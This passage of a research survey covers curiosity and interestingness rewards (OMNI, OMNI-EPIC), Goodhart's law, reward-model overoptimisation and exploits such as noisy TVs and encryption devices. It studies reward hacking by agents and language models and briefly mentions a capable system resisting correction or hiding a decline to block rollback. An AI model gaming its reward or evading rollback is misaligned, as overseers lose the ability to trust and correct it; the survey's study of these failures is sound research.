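- 15 interesting tasks, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe
- 90 boring tasks that repeated these with different numbers, such as "collect 7 wood"
- 1,023 tasks that were too hard, which the experiment always counted as failures

The language model, GPT-3, received a description of the game, some examples of interesting choices and a list of tasks the agent already did well. The program weighted each task by learning progress, then multiplied the weight by 0.001 if GPT-3 labelled the task boring, so a boring task came up a thousandth as often as an interesting one with the same learning progress.

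Zhang and colleagues also tested OMNI in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and in AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen. The table gives the median of ten runs. A task counts as learned at a 20% success rate in Crafter and BabyAI, and above 60% in AI2-THOR.

| Result | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter: interesting and boring tasks learned, of 105 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
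| Crafter: interesting tasks learned, of 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter: average success on interesting tasks | 10% | 52% | 78% |
| BabyAI: tasks learned, of 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR: tasks learned | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, the OMNI agent even learned more of the boring tasks than the agent guided by learning progress alone, presumably because the interesting tasks taught skills that the boring ones needed. GPT-3 did almost as well as a perfect judge that Zhang and colleagues built for comparison.

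But the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring, and the difference between making a pickaxe and collecting a seventh piece of wood is fairly obvious. Further tests with combined tasks and reworded duplicates gave similar results, but those cases are obvious too.

The kitchen experiment was more open-ended because GPT-4 invented the tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The two comparison methods used randomly assembled tasks, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing bread. Some of OMNI's advantage may therefore come from GPT-4's ability to suggest feasible tasks, whether or not they were interesting.

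### OMNI-EPIC

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, extended the idea from tasks to whole environments. The system keeps an archive of the tasks it has tried and repeats five steps:

1. A language model reads a few similar tasks from the archive, including failures, and proposes a new one.
2. A language model writes the environment and its reward as computer code, with up to five attempts to fix errors.
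3. A second check compares the task with its closest relatives in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different.
4. A simulated robot trains on the task, starting from the skills it learned on a similar one.
5. A separate piece of code checks for success. If the robot fails, the system can modify the task and try again.

In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, and the system then combined the two. The robot learned 16 tasks in that run and failed at 6, while the second check rejected 1.

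Faldor and colleagues argue that the success check is less open to reward hacking than the reward, because the robot doesn't train on it. But in a study with 50 participants, the check matched people's judgements only 72.7% of the time. A task wrongly marked as a success enters the archive, where it can become the starting point for later tasks.

Faldor and colleagues tested whether the judgements of interestingness helped by removing both the request for interesting tasks and the second check. The resulting tasks were less varied in their descriptions and code. The full system also solved more tasks that a language model judged interesting, but this is weaker evidence because the system already used a language model to select interesting tasks.

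### Is the judge another proxy?

Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to develop faults once a system optimises against it, for example if someone trains a task generator to produce whatever the model rates highly. They propose collecting people's judgements as often as necessary and retraining the model on them, an approach they call *open-endedness with human feedback*.

Neither OMNI nor OMNI-EPIC tested this. In Crafter, GPT-3 sorted a fixed list of tasks, so no generator could adapt to its preferences. OMNI-EPIC's generator invented tasks, but Faldor and colleagues did not train it to satisfy the second check, which rejected only 1 of 23 tasks in the run described above. The good results therefore come from conditions that put little optimisation pressure on the judge.

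*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* raises a different objection, which would apply even if nothing exploited the judge. A language model estimates what a person would want to learn next, but a machine that knows different things and learns differently may benefit from something else. It also isn't clear that a language model can tell promising directions from dead ends in fields people have not explored. The paper accepts that OMNI has worked in practice and offers no experiment showing where it would fail.

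The paper instead proposes predicting future learning from past learning, because an agent can measure its learning progress on a task only after working on it. The paper proves, in an idealised mathematical setting, that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. Experiments with simple computing systems, including a cellular automaton, support this result, but none involved an agent choosing tasks. An agent that chose tasks using this result could still give up on peeling an egg just before it would have succeeded.

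## What goes wrong when a proxy is optimised hard?

Surprise, regret, learning progress and a language model's judgement are all proxies. When training optimises a proxy hard, the score at best overstates the improvement. In worse cases, the score keeps rising while what the designer wanted declines.

Goodhart's original remark about monetary policy was narrower than the slogan now called Goodhart's law. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the familiar sentence about measures and targets in a 1997 article on audits of British universities. As the law spread, people applied its name to several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of them.

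### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for luck. Suppose a designer tests 1,000 versions of a robot vacuum, each in a different flat, and keeps the one with the heaviest bag. The winner is probably a good cleaner, but it probably also had an unusually dirty flat. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives another example, choosing basketball players by height alone.

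*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimisation goes beyond the conditions in which anyone has observed the link between proxy and goal. At normal suction, a fuller bag means a cleaner floor. At ten times that suction, the robot might strip fibres from the carpet, filling the bag while damaging the floor.

*Causal* Goodhart happens when acting on the proxy bypasses whatever linked it to the goal. Flats might end up cleaner when the robot visits more rooms, but only because open doors make both visiting and cleaning easier. A robot rewarded for visits could then visit every room with its suction off.

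*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the story, perhaps untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. PAIRED's level-building adversary did something similar when it earned its reward by building simple race tracks that happened to favour the antagonist.

A single failure can involve several of these mechanisms. Regressional Goodhart is the only one that designers cannot avoid, because every inexact measure contains some error. It is also the easiest to allow for. *Embedded Agency* recommends Bayes' rule, which here means subtracting the part of a high score that is probably luck. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range.

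### How much depends on the tail

A small calculation shows how far these effects can differ. Suppose each candidate policy has a true value and an independent error, both drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and the proxy is their sum. We then pick the candidate with the highest proxy score out of 1,000.

The proxy has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on average, which gives a winning score of 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. A formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the winner's expected true value when both means are zero:

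expected true value = proxy score × Var(value) / [Var(value) + Var(error)]

With equal variances, the winner's true value averages half its score, or about 2.3. Selecting directly on true value would have found a candidate worth 3.24. Selecting on the proxy is still far better than choosing at random, and more selection keeps helping.

In the next case, the error has a *heavy tail*, which means that the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. The table uses a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled so that the error still has a variance of 1. All figures are approximate averages.

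| Error | Candidates | Winning proxy score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Normal | 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000 | 8.3 | 0.65 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000,000 | 81 | 0.06 |

When the error is heavy-tailed, searching a thousand times as many candidates raises the proxy score about tenfold but loses most of the true value. A proxy score of 10 can come from a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or from a true value of 0 and an error of 10. If true value and error are both normally distributed, the first combination is about 70 billion times as likely as the second, because two moderately rare events are more likely than one extremely rare one. If the error is heavy-tailed, the second combination is about 18,000 times as likely as the first, so the top scorers are mostly ordinary candidates with very large errors.

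Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a proxy's error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of candidates above a proxy threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers.

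Simulators could plausibly produce errors of this kind. Most flaws in simulated physics change a robot's speed by a few per cent, but a few throw it across the arena. A search for fast robots would tend to find one of these larger flaws eventually.

Light-tailed error alone does not guarantee a good outcome, because it also matters whether the error is independent of true value. In another of Kwa and colleagues' examples, true value is standard normal, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2, but only for candidates whose true value lies between −1 and 1. Other candidates have no error. The highest scorers then come almost entirely from the middle group, so even unlimited selection cannot push their typical true value above 1.

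### Is any proxy safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe however an agent optimises it. Let J₁(π) be a policy's expected return on one reward function and J₂(π) its expected return on another. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ in the set under consideration such that:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

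Switching from π to π′ raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth half as much to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always or never cleans each room, because no choice of rooms then scores higher on the proxy than another while being worth less to the owner.

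That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else averages 0.5 both on the proxy and in value to the owner. One that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic 40% of the time, averages 0.4 on the proxy and 1.4 in value to the owner. Switching from the second behaviour to the first would raise the proxy score by 0.1 but lower the value to the owner by 0.9.

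Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same score. The same is true if we consider only policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy, or only policies that are almost free of randomness.

For a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy does exist under mild conditions, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects. It also proves a similar impossibility result for errors in learned world models, but finds no matching guarantee for finite sets. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers only two policies, the trained policy and a reference policy, and shows that its repaired proxy is unhackable relative to them.

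The impossibility theorem establishes only that a bad pair of policies exists. It doesn't show how much the owner would lose or whether training would ever move from one policy to the other. The definition also counts harmless cases. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle stop washing dishes and solve climate change, which would lower the proxy and raise true value. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and add that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". How far a given proxy can be optimised before true value falls is therefore mostly an empirical question.

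### Over-optimisation curves

The best measurements of over-optimisation come from language models. Developers train these models to score well on a *reward model*, a neural network that learns from people's comparisons to predict which of two answers they would prefer. Asking people to check every stage of this training is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels. Then they optimised answers against each proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for those answers.

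They optimised in two ways: reinforcement learning, and *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one. If d is the square root of that divergence, their results fit two curves:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

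Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first and β how fast the gains erode. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score, 1.25, at d = 2.5. The gold score falls back to its starting value of zero at d = 5 and is negative beyond that, even though the proxy score rises throughout.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, although the proxies were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

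Independent, normally distributed error cannot explain a falling gold score, as the calculation above shows. Gao and colleagues mainly attributed the fall to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They thought their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

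*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, so the decline does not depend on an explicit score to exploit.

### What larger experiments found

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, as well as on the permitted divergence from the original policy, K. Their answer is roughly:

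gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two limits the real improvement. With little data, moving further from the original policy brings no more real improvement, and if the policy has to stay close to the original, more data doesn't help. Both limits loosen slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 40%.

The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the measured peaks. For the smallest proxy, a plain log M fitted about equally well, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for slow growth.

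Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied judges that are language models, so their results are relevant to models of interestingness. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and compared pairs of short stories. Some gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes.

The judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed more often with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writers trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating. Within one judge's training, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy also produced a better writer than a later one with 82.3%. A judge's accuracy on existing work is therefore a poor guide to how well it withstands optimisation. The reasoning and verdict-only judges also differed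 in how they learned, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference between their writers.

The gold judge was also a proxy. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated writer opened with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues asked a much larger model to compare the rival writers' best stories, the verdict-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, too narrow a margin to show which side was better.

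### Do more capable agents exploit proxies more?

Pan and colleagues tested deliberately flawed rewards in 2022. According to Skalse and colleagues, optimising these rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The other main result, as Metoyer (2026) summarises it in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, was that more capable agents exploited the flaws more, sometimes with sharp transitions. Such transitions make it harder to extrapolate from weaker agents, because the true return can look fine until it collapses.

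*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists conflicting later evidence on how model size affects over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters over-optimised by almost the same amount. In the work on methods without a separate reward model, a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one.

Raychev and colleagues' results are closer to Pan's. Under judges that reasoned before judging, the gold ratings of the two smallest writers peaked near the end of training, which lasted about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter writer's rating peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter writer's around step 130. The largest writer also reached the highest peak, so greater ability brought larger gains as well as an earlier decline.

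A flawed reward can also mislead weak learners. In Metoyer's experiments, small agents had a button that directly satisfied their artificial needs, and they almost never learned the task. The best policy for their combined reward would have completed the task, so a better optimiser would have done better.

These findings are compatible if a more capable agent comes closer to the best policy for its reward, which helps when that policy is good and hurts when it isn't. "Capability" also covers several things, including model size, the amount of training and the range of available actions. Two or three model sizes are too few to establish a general trend, and none of the language model studies described here used a writer or policy larger than 8 billion parameters.

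### Can designers stop in time?

Gao's curves rise before they fall, which suggests limiting how far the proxy is optimised. Designers can end training early or subtract a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice with some care. Kwa and colleagues also prove that a penalty on divergence works when true value and the proxy's error are independent and both have light tails. If true value also has no upper bound, gradually relaxing the penalty then lets it grow without limit.

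How optimisation is limited matters, though. Gao and colleagues found that a divergence penalty worked much like early stopping and gave no better gold score at a given divergence. A penalty that is too strong can also lose most of the benefit of optimisation. With Raychev and colleagues' verdict-only judge, the weakest penalty produced the best writer, with a peak gold rating of about 1,120, compared with less than 380 for the strongest.

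If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a divergence penalty may not limit the damage at all. Suppose an agent behaves as before except that, one time in a million, it triggers an error worth 10 million points. Its average proxy score rises by 10, but it is no more useful than before. With the heavy-tailed distribution in the table, the divergence is only about 0.00004, so the penalty is negligible.

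Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light ones. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to exploit in this way. That is reassuring about those models, but Gao's gold scores still fell, probably because errors and true value were not independent.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, object that nobody can predict the point where optimising a proxy stops helping. Whether further optimisation is useful, useless or harmful depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between proxy and goal. Measuring that tail would require a formal statement of the goal, and designers use a proxy because they don't have one. Maier and colleagues consider harm a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since the gap can grow along any dimension the proxy leaves out.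 They argue that a sufficiently capable system could resist correction, so finding the point by passing it might be irreversible. They call for a principled limit on optimisation, either by stopping early with a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity.

Aouad and colleagues come closest to a rule for choosing the limit. In their theory, the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to a prompt. But the theory assumes that true rewards are normally distributed, and in their experiments they used the gold model to locate each peak. They therefore tested how high the peak would be, but not whether a designer could find it without a gold model.

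Maier and colleagues seem right that the breaking point is unknown in advance, but this is also a problem for their remedy, because nobody can say how wide a safety margin should be without knowing where the danger begins. Their argument that harm is the default also extrapolates from results about particular probability distributions. A designer may not need to predict the breaking point if they can notice the decline soon after it begins and go back to an earlier version. That requires a second, more trustworthy measure, and an agent that cannot hide the decline or prevent the rollback.

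Those conditions are easier to meet for a chatbot than for an agent in open-ended training. A chatbot starts from a language model that already behaves tolerably, so it makes sense to keep it close to that model. A robot trained with a curiosity reward often starts from random behaviour that is not worth preserving. Researchers who trained curiosity-driven agents on Atari could check the game's own score, but an endless series of generated worlds may have no such score. Stopping early also gives up the continued learning that those worlds were meant to provide.

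## How do agents exploit curiosity and novelty rewards?

The best-known failure of curiosity rewards involves a television that shows random images. An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can stay in front of the screen and collect reward indefinitely, because it can never predict the next image. The agent is working correctly, since watching the screen maximises its reward.

### Why noise stays rewarding

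A coin toss is the simplest version of the television. Let heads be 1 and tails 0, and suppose the agent predicts a number p. Its expected squared error is:

½(1 − p)² + ½p² = ¼ + (p − ½)²

The best prediction is ½, which removes the second term but leaves the first. However many tosses the agent has seen, it earns at least 0.25 on average for the next one.

A corridor yields less curiosity reward than a coin because the agent can learn to predict what it will see there. Suppose the next observation in some square is always 1, the agent again starts by predicting ½, and each visit halves its prediction error. The rewards, which are the squared errors, are 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0156 and so on, and even an endless series of visits adds up to only ⅓. A hundred coin tosses add up to about 25. The agent would have to find a new square at every step to collect reward as fast as it does from the coin.

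Burda and colleagues point out that a regular event can be just as unpredictable to the agent as a random one if the agent has a weak learning algorithm or can see only part of the situation.

Burda and colleagues had not seen the problem in their video games, so they built it into a maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned one point for reaching it. Without a curiosity reward it never found the goal, and with one it usually learned to get there every time. They then added a television and an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably if they trained for long enough. An agent with only a curiosity reward would have had less reason to leave the television, because it would not have earned the point for reaching the goal.

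One of the two methods in this test used an inverse model, which is supposed to filter out whatever the agent doesn't control. It filters out leaves moving in a breeze, but not a TV that the agent controls with a remote. A change of channel shows that the agent pressed the button, so encoding the screen helps the inverse model infer the agent's action. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes this weakness to noise that the agent can trigger.

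### How well the remedies work

Schmidhuber ran into this problem soon after proposing prediction error as a reward, and his second version, which rewards learning progress, was the first attempt to solve it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues instead train the agent to estimate how noisy each outcome is, and subtract that estimate from the prediction error. The table shows these rewards for the coin and the corridor, assuming that the noise estimate starts at zero and ends up correct.

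| Reward | Corridor, first visit | Corridor, later | Coin, first toss | Coin, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Error minus estimated noise | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 0.19 | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

Random network distillation also soon stops rewarding the agent for watching the coin, because there are only two images and the predictor quickly learns both. With a screen of fresh static, every image is new, so the reward lasts longer, until the predictor has learned to generalise across static images.

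*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) compares several of these methods. Its version of learning progress uses two networks. One predicts the next observation, and the other predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the predicted old error minus the actual new error, both on a logarithmic scale.

In a test with images of handwritten digits, a 0 was always followed by the same image, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The learning-progress reward fell to zero for both after about 150 steps. A reward that subtracts estimated noise took about 400 steps to reach zero, and for part of that time it was higher for the random digits than for the repeated 0s. A method that rewards images unlike those in the agent's memory kept giving higher rewards for the random digits.

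Another test used a simulated car in a valley. An extra control let the agent freeze the car and see random numbers instead of its position and speed. The table shows how much of the range of positions and speeds the agent covered with five of the seven methods.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
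| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Prediction error with an inverse model | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Learning progress lost the least coverage when noise was added, but four of the seven methods covered more than it did without noise. Its six-point lead over disagreement in the noisy version is small, given that results varied by about 15 points across five runs. In a three-room maze with 2,176 possible positions, it visited about 1,348 on average across three noise conditions, 7.6% more than the runner-up. It was also best in four of six comparisons on Atari games.

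The old remedy seems to resist noise, and Hou and colleagues have made it efficient enough to use on images. Their theory is weaker than their experiments. They describe the reward as rising and falling with information gain, but they prove only that it is at least a fixed multiple of the gain and that the two reach zero together. An agent could therefore still earn a large reward for learning a little. The proof also assumes the same kind of bell-shaped noise everywhere.

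Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that bonuses based on information gain fade to zero once the agent is sure how its environment works. Prediction-error bonuses are not guaranteed to fade, and a bonus that persists can permanently pull the agent away from the best policy for its task.

This guarantee depends on what the agent is rewarded for learning. Belikov gives the example of a fair die. Each throw gives the agent log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information about which face came up, so an agent rewarded for learning the state of the world could throw the die for ever. Caron and colleagues instead reward learning about the rules of the world, in this case the odds of each face, and after enough throws the agent has little left to learn about those.

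### Rewards that fade too soon

A reward that fades can cause the opposite problem. Ecoffet and colleagues built Go-Explore to address two failures they blamed on fading rewards: agents lost track of promising places (detachment) or couldn't get back to them (derailment).

A small calculation shows why the reward may not pull an agent back. Suppose every step in familiar territory earns 0.1, every step in unexplored territory earns 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Staying put is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. If the unexplored territory is d steps away, going there is worth:

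1 + 9 × 0.9ᵈ

At ten steps this comes to about 4.1, so the agent should go. At 50 steps it is about 1.05, a 5% difference that a learning program could easily miss.

Derailment, in which random exploratory actions knock the agent off its route, makes it even harder to return to a place it has already reached. If one action in 20 is random and any random action ruins the route, the agent completes a 50-step route only 0.95⁵⁰ of the time, or about 8%. More curiosity doesn't help with this, so Go-Explore doesn't explore until the agent has returned.

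In Hou and colleagues' run on Montezuma's Revenge, the learning-progress reward shrank as the agent had less left to learn in the area it knew, then jumped at around 20 million steps when the agent entered a new region. The reward was therefore weak just before the discovery, when it would have helped the agent most.

### Toys and trivial skills

Rewards for control, or empowerment, have a different weakness, which Belikov compares to a computer game that hooks its player. An agent might keep flipping a switch with many settings because the switch responds immediately and predictably. A robot with a notebook could write random letters, each worth log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. Two agents could also earn reward by echoing each other's arbitrary messages.

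Some formulas even reward control that the agent doesn't have. In one of Belikov's examples, a dealer turns over ten cards and stacks them on a table, while a robot waves left for each red card and right for each black one. The robot's ten actions can then be worked out from the stack, so a formula that measures only how well the outcome reveals the actions gives the robot 10 bits, although it hasn't influenced any of the cards. A stricter formula, which gives no credit for actions that the cards determine, removes this reward, but the robot can still earn the full amount with its notebook.

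Skill discovery fails in a similar way. DIAYN only requires that a second network can identify which skill the agent is using. Suppose the agent starts at the centre of a circle and has four skills. It can use a different quarter of the circle for each skill and earn the full 2 bits, whether it moves ten metres or one centimetre. With 64 skills, it could earn 6 bits by dividing the same small circle into 64 slices. If the second network classifies whole movements instead of single positions, a robot arm might just wave in 64 slightly different ways.

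The reward formula has no distance term, so a set of slightly different poses can earn as much as a repertoire of useful skills. Noisy position readings would force the poses further apart, but only far enough for the network to distinguish them.

### High reward, little knowledge

Viteri and colleagues tested whether these agents, even if they waste time, still learn whatever there is to learn. They used the alarm machine described at the start, where playing keeps a display active, while inspecting turns the display off but reveals whether the alarm will ever ring.

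One policy is at least as informative as another if its records are enough to simulate the other's records, whichever world the agent is in. An agent that inspected can simulate the records from playing by copying its own alarm readings and generating the display's output from the rule, which it knows. An agent that played can't simulate the inspection, because the alarm may still ring later however long it has been silent, so the agent can only guess what inspecting would have shown. Inspecting is therefore strictly more informative.

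Several popular rewards are still higher for playing than for inspecting. A fair coin decides the colour on the display, so each reading of the display earns one bit of surprise, however many times the agent has read it. The agent's buttons change the digit, which earns one bit of empowerment every second step, or half a bit per step on average. An inspecting agent earns no empowerment. As with the count bonus, better training wouldn't change this.

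Information gain works much better than the other rewards. It gives the inspecting policy a higher total over any finite period, and over an infinite one if later rewards are discounted. It fails only over an infinite period without discounting, when both policies total 2 bits because the playing agent's uncertainty gradually shrinks as the silence continues. A practical system with a deadline or a discount factor wouldn't have this problem.

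The exact formula for learning matters too. In another example there are 16 equally likely worlds, which differ in four yes-or-no facts. The agent can learn all four facts at once, or learn three of them one after another and never learn the fourth. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. Now suppose the reward is the total change in the agent's probabilities:

- **All four at once:** one world rises from 1/16 to 1 and the other 15 fall to 0, a total change of 1.875.
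- **Three in turn:** each fact removes half of the remaining probability and moves it to the other worlds, a change of 1 each time and 3 in total.

The agent earns more for knowing less, because the formula rewards the number of times it changes its mind.

Viteri and colleagues also show that if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each a nonzero probability, a strictly more informative policy always earns more total information gain. They construct a score with the same property for any set of worlds, but no algorithm can calculate it in general. On 22 small test problems, a simplified version of the score left the agent better informed than a standard belief-based reward did on 18, tied on two and lost on two. An earlier benchmark had produced no wins, so the practical advantage is uncertain.

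### The encryption objection

An agent can't exploit a reward for learning progress by watching coin tosses, because they have no pattern to learn. A more capable agent might exploit it by building something that looks random but turns out to have a pattern.

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) argued that the pursuit of compression progress explains curiosity, art, science and even jokes. He presented the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit, an AI conference that The New Atlantis (2009) covered live. During the questions, AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that science helps an agent compress its observations, but objected that a device that encrypts a simple stream of ones and zeros and then reveals the key would help far more.

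The exploit would work like this:

1. The device secretly picks a random key of, say, 256 bits.
2. It uses the key to encrypt a million zeros and shows the agent the result.
3. The result looks random, so the agent needs about a million bits to store it.
4. The device reveals the key. The agent can now store the key and a short decryption program instead, and earns a reward of nearly a million bits.
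5. The device picks a new key and starts again.

The device has to generate the key without the agent seeing it, because an agent that already knew the key could compress the stream from the start. Each round produces real compression progress, so a test for noise would not detect the exploit. But the agent learns nothing about the world except a series of numbers generated by its own device.

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) discusses a similar objection by Steve Rayhawk. A random-number program turns a seed of n bits into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits. With n = 40, the agent first sees about a trillion bits of apparent noise, then finds the 40-bit seed and compresses the whole sequence to almost nothing.

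Looks shows that the objection depends on how the agent measures compression. If the agent counts only the length of a description, it can write a short program that tries every seed until one fits. That program is already about as short as one containing the seed, so finding the seed earns nothing. If the agent also counts the logarithm of the running time, finding the seed saves about log₂ n bits, or roughly 5 in this example.

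That reply works for an idealised agent with unlimited time. Schmidhuber's principle is meant for agents with limited computing power, which can't try every seed, and Looks accepts that the objection stands for them. He suggests weighting the data by importance, so that the agent is rewarded for compressing books or pictures of faces but not sequences generated from seeds. This would probably work, but somebody has to choose the weights, which a universal formula for curiosity was supposed to make unnecessary.

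Looks thanks Rayhawk and Schmidhuber for discussions but reports no reply from Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber's 2026 paper with Vincent Herrmann, *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, treats past progress as a guide to future progress. By that standard, the encryption device could look very promising, since it has delivered a million bits in every round so far.

Nobody has reported an agent building such a device, and a small agent in a maze couldn't. Yudkowsky argues more generally that people who propose a goal tend to imagine good ways of achieving it and overlook the one that scores highest. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of his Stanford talk, illustrates this with a robot that has to fill a cauldron. A score of 1 for full and 0 for empty is adequate if those are the only two options, but not if the robot can do more, such as flood the workshop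 to be slightly surer that the cauldron is full. The same reasoning suggests that rewarding compression progress could work well in today's experiments and still fail with a more capable agent.

### When exploring is dangerous

Even an agent that explored perfectly could get into trouble, because some experiments can't be undone. The alarm machine has an irreversible choice. In another of Viteri and colleagues' examples, the agent can learn either of two facts, but learning one makes it impossible to ever learn the other, so no policy explores that world completely.

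An irreversible choice can also be fatal. Video games hide this problem because a player who dies starts again at the opening screen. Burda and colleagues' curious agents treated death as another event, "to be avoided only if it is boring". A robot at the top of a staircase can't start again after a fall, yet a novelty reward is highest for the step it has never taken.

Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter proved a general result about such traps in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021). An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if its expected return converges to the best return still available to it. They showed that an agent with this guarantee in every environment a computer could simulate, including ones with chance events, will with probability 1 be either destroyed or incapacitated (roughly, left without the power to affect what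 happens). The proof assumes that the agent never reaches a situation where it is already sure of nearly the maximum reward.

Suppose an agent has never pulled a certain lever. In some possible world that fits everything the agent has seen, pulling it brings enormous reward forever. An agent that must do well in that world too has to pull the lever eventually, even though it may destroy the agent in the real world.

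If the agent cuts its exploration enough to have a real chance of avoiding a deadly lever, it is no longer guaranteed to find a rewarding one. If it pulls the lever with probability 1/1,000 at every step, its chance of leaving the lever alone for 10,000 steps is about 0.005%. If the probability at step n is instead 1/n², starting from the second step, the chance that it never pulls the lever is exactly one half, whether the lever is deadly or very rewarding.

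The theorem doesn't say how long the agent will last, and no practical system is guaranteed to succeed in every computable world. A curious robot built for a narrower range of environments may never take an action that permanently harms it. The theorem is a stronger challenge to the common assumption in reinforcement learning theory that an agent can recover from any mistake. Methods developed under that assumption offer little protection where a mistake can do permanent damage, such as a fall down a staircase.

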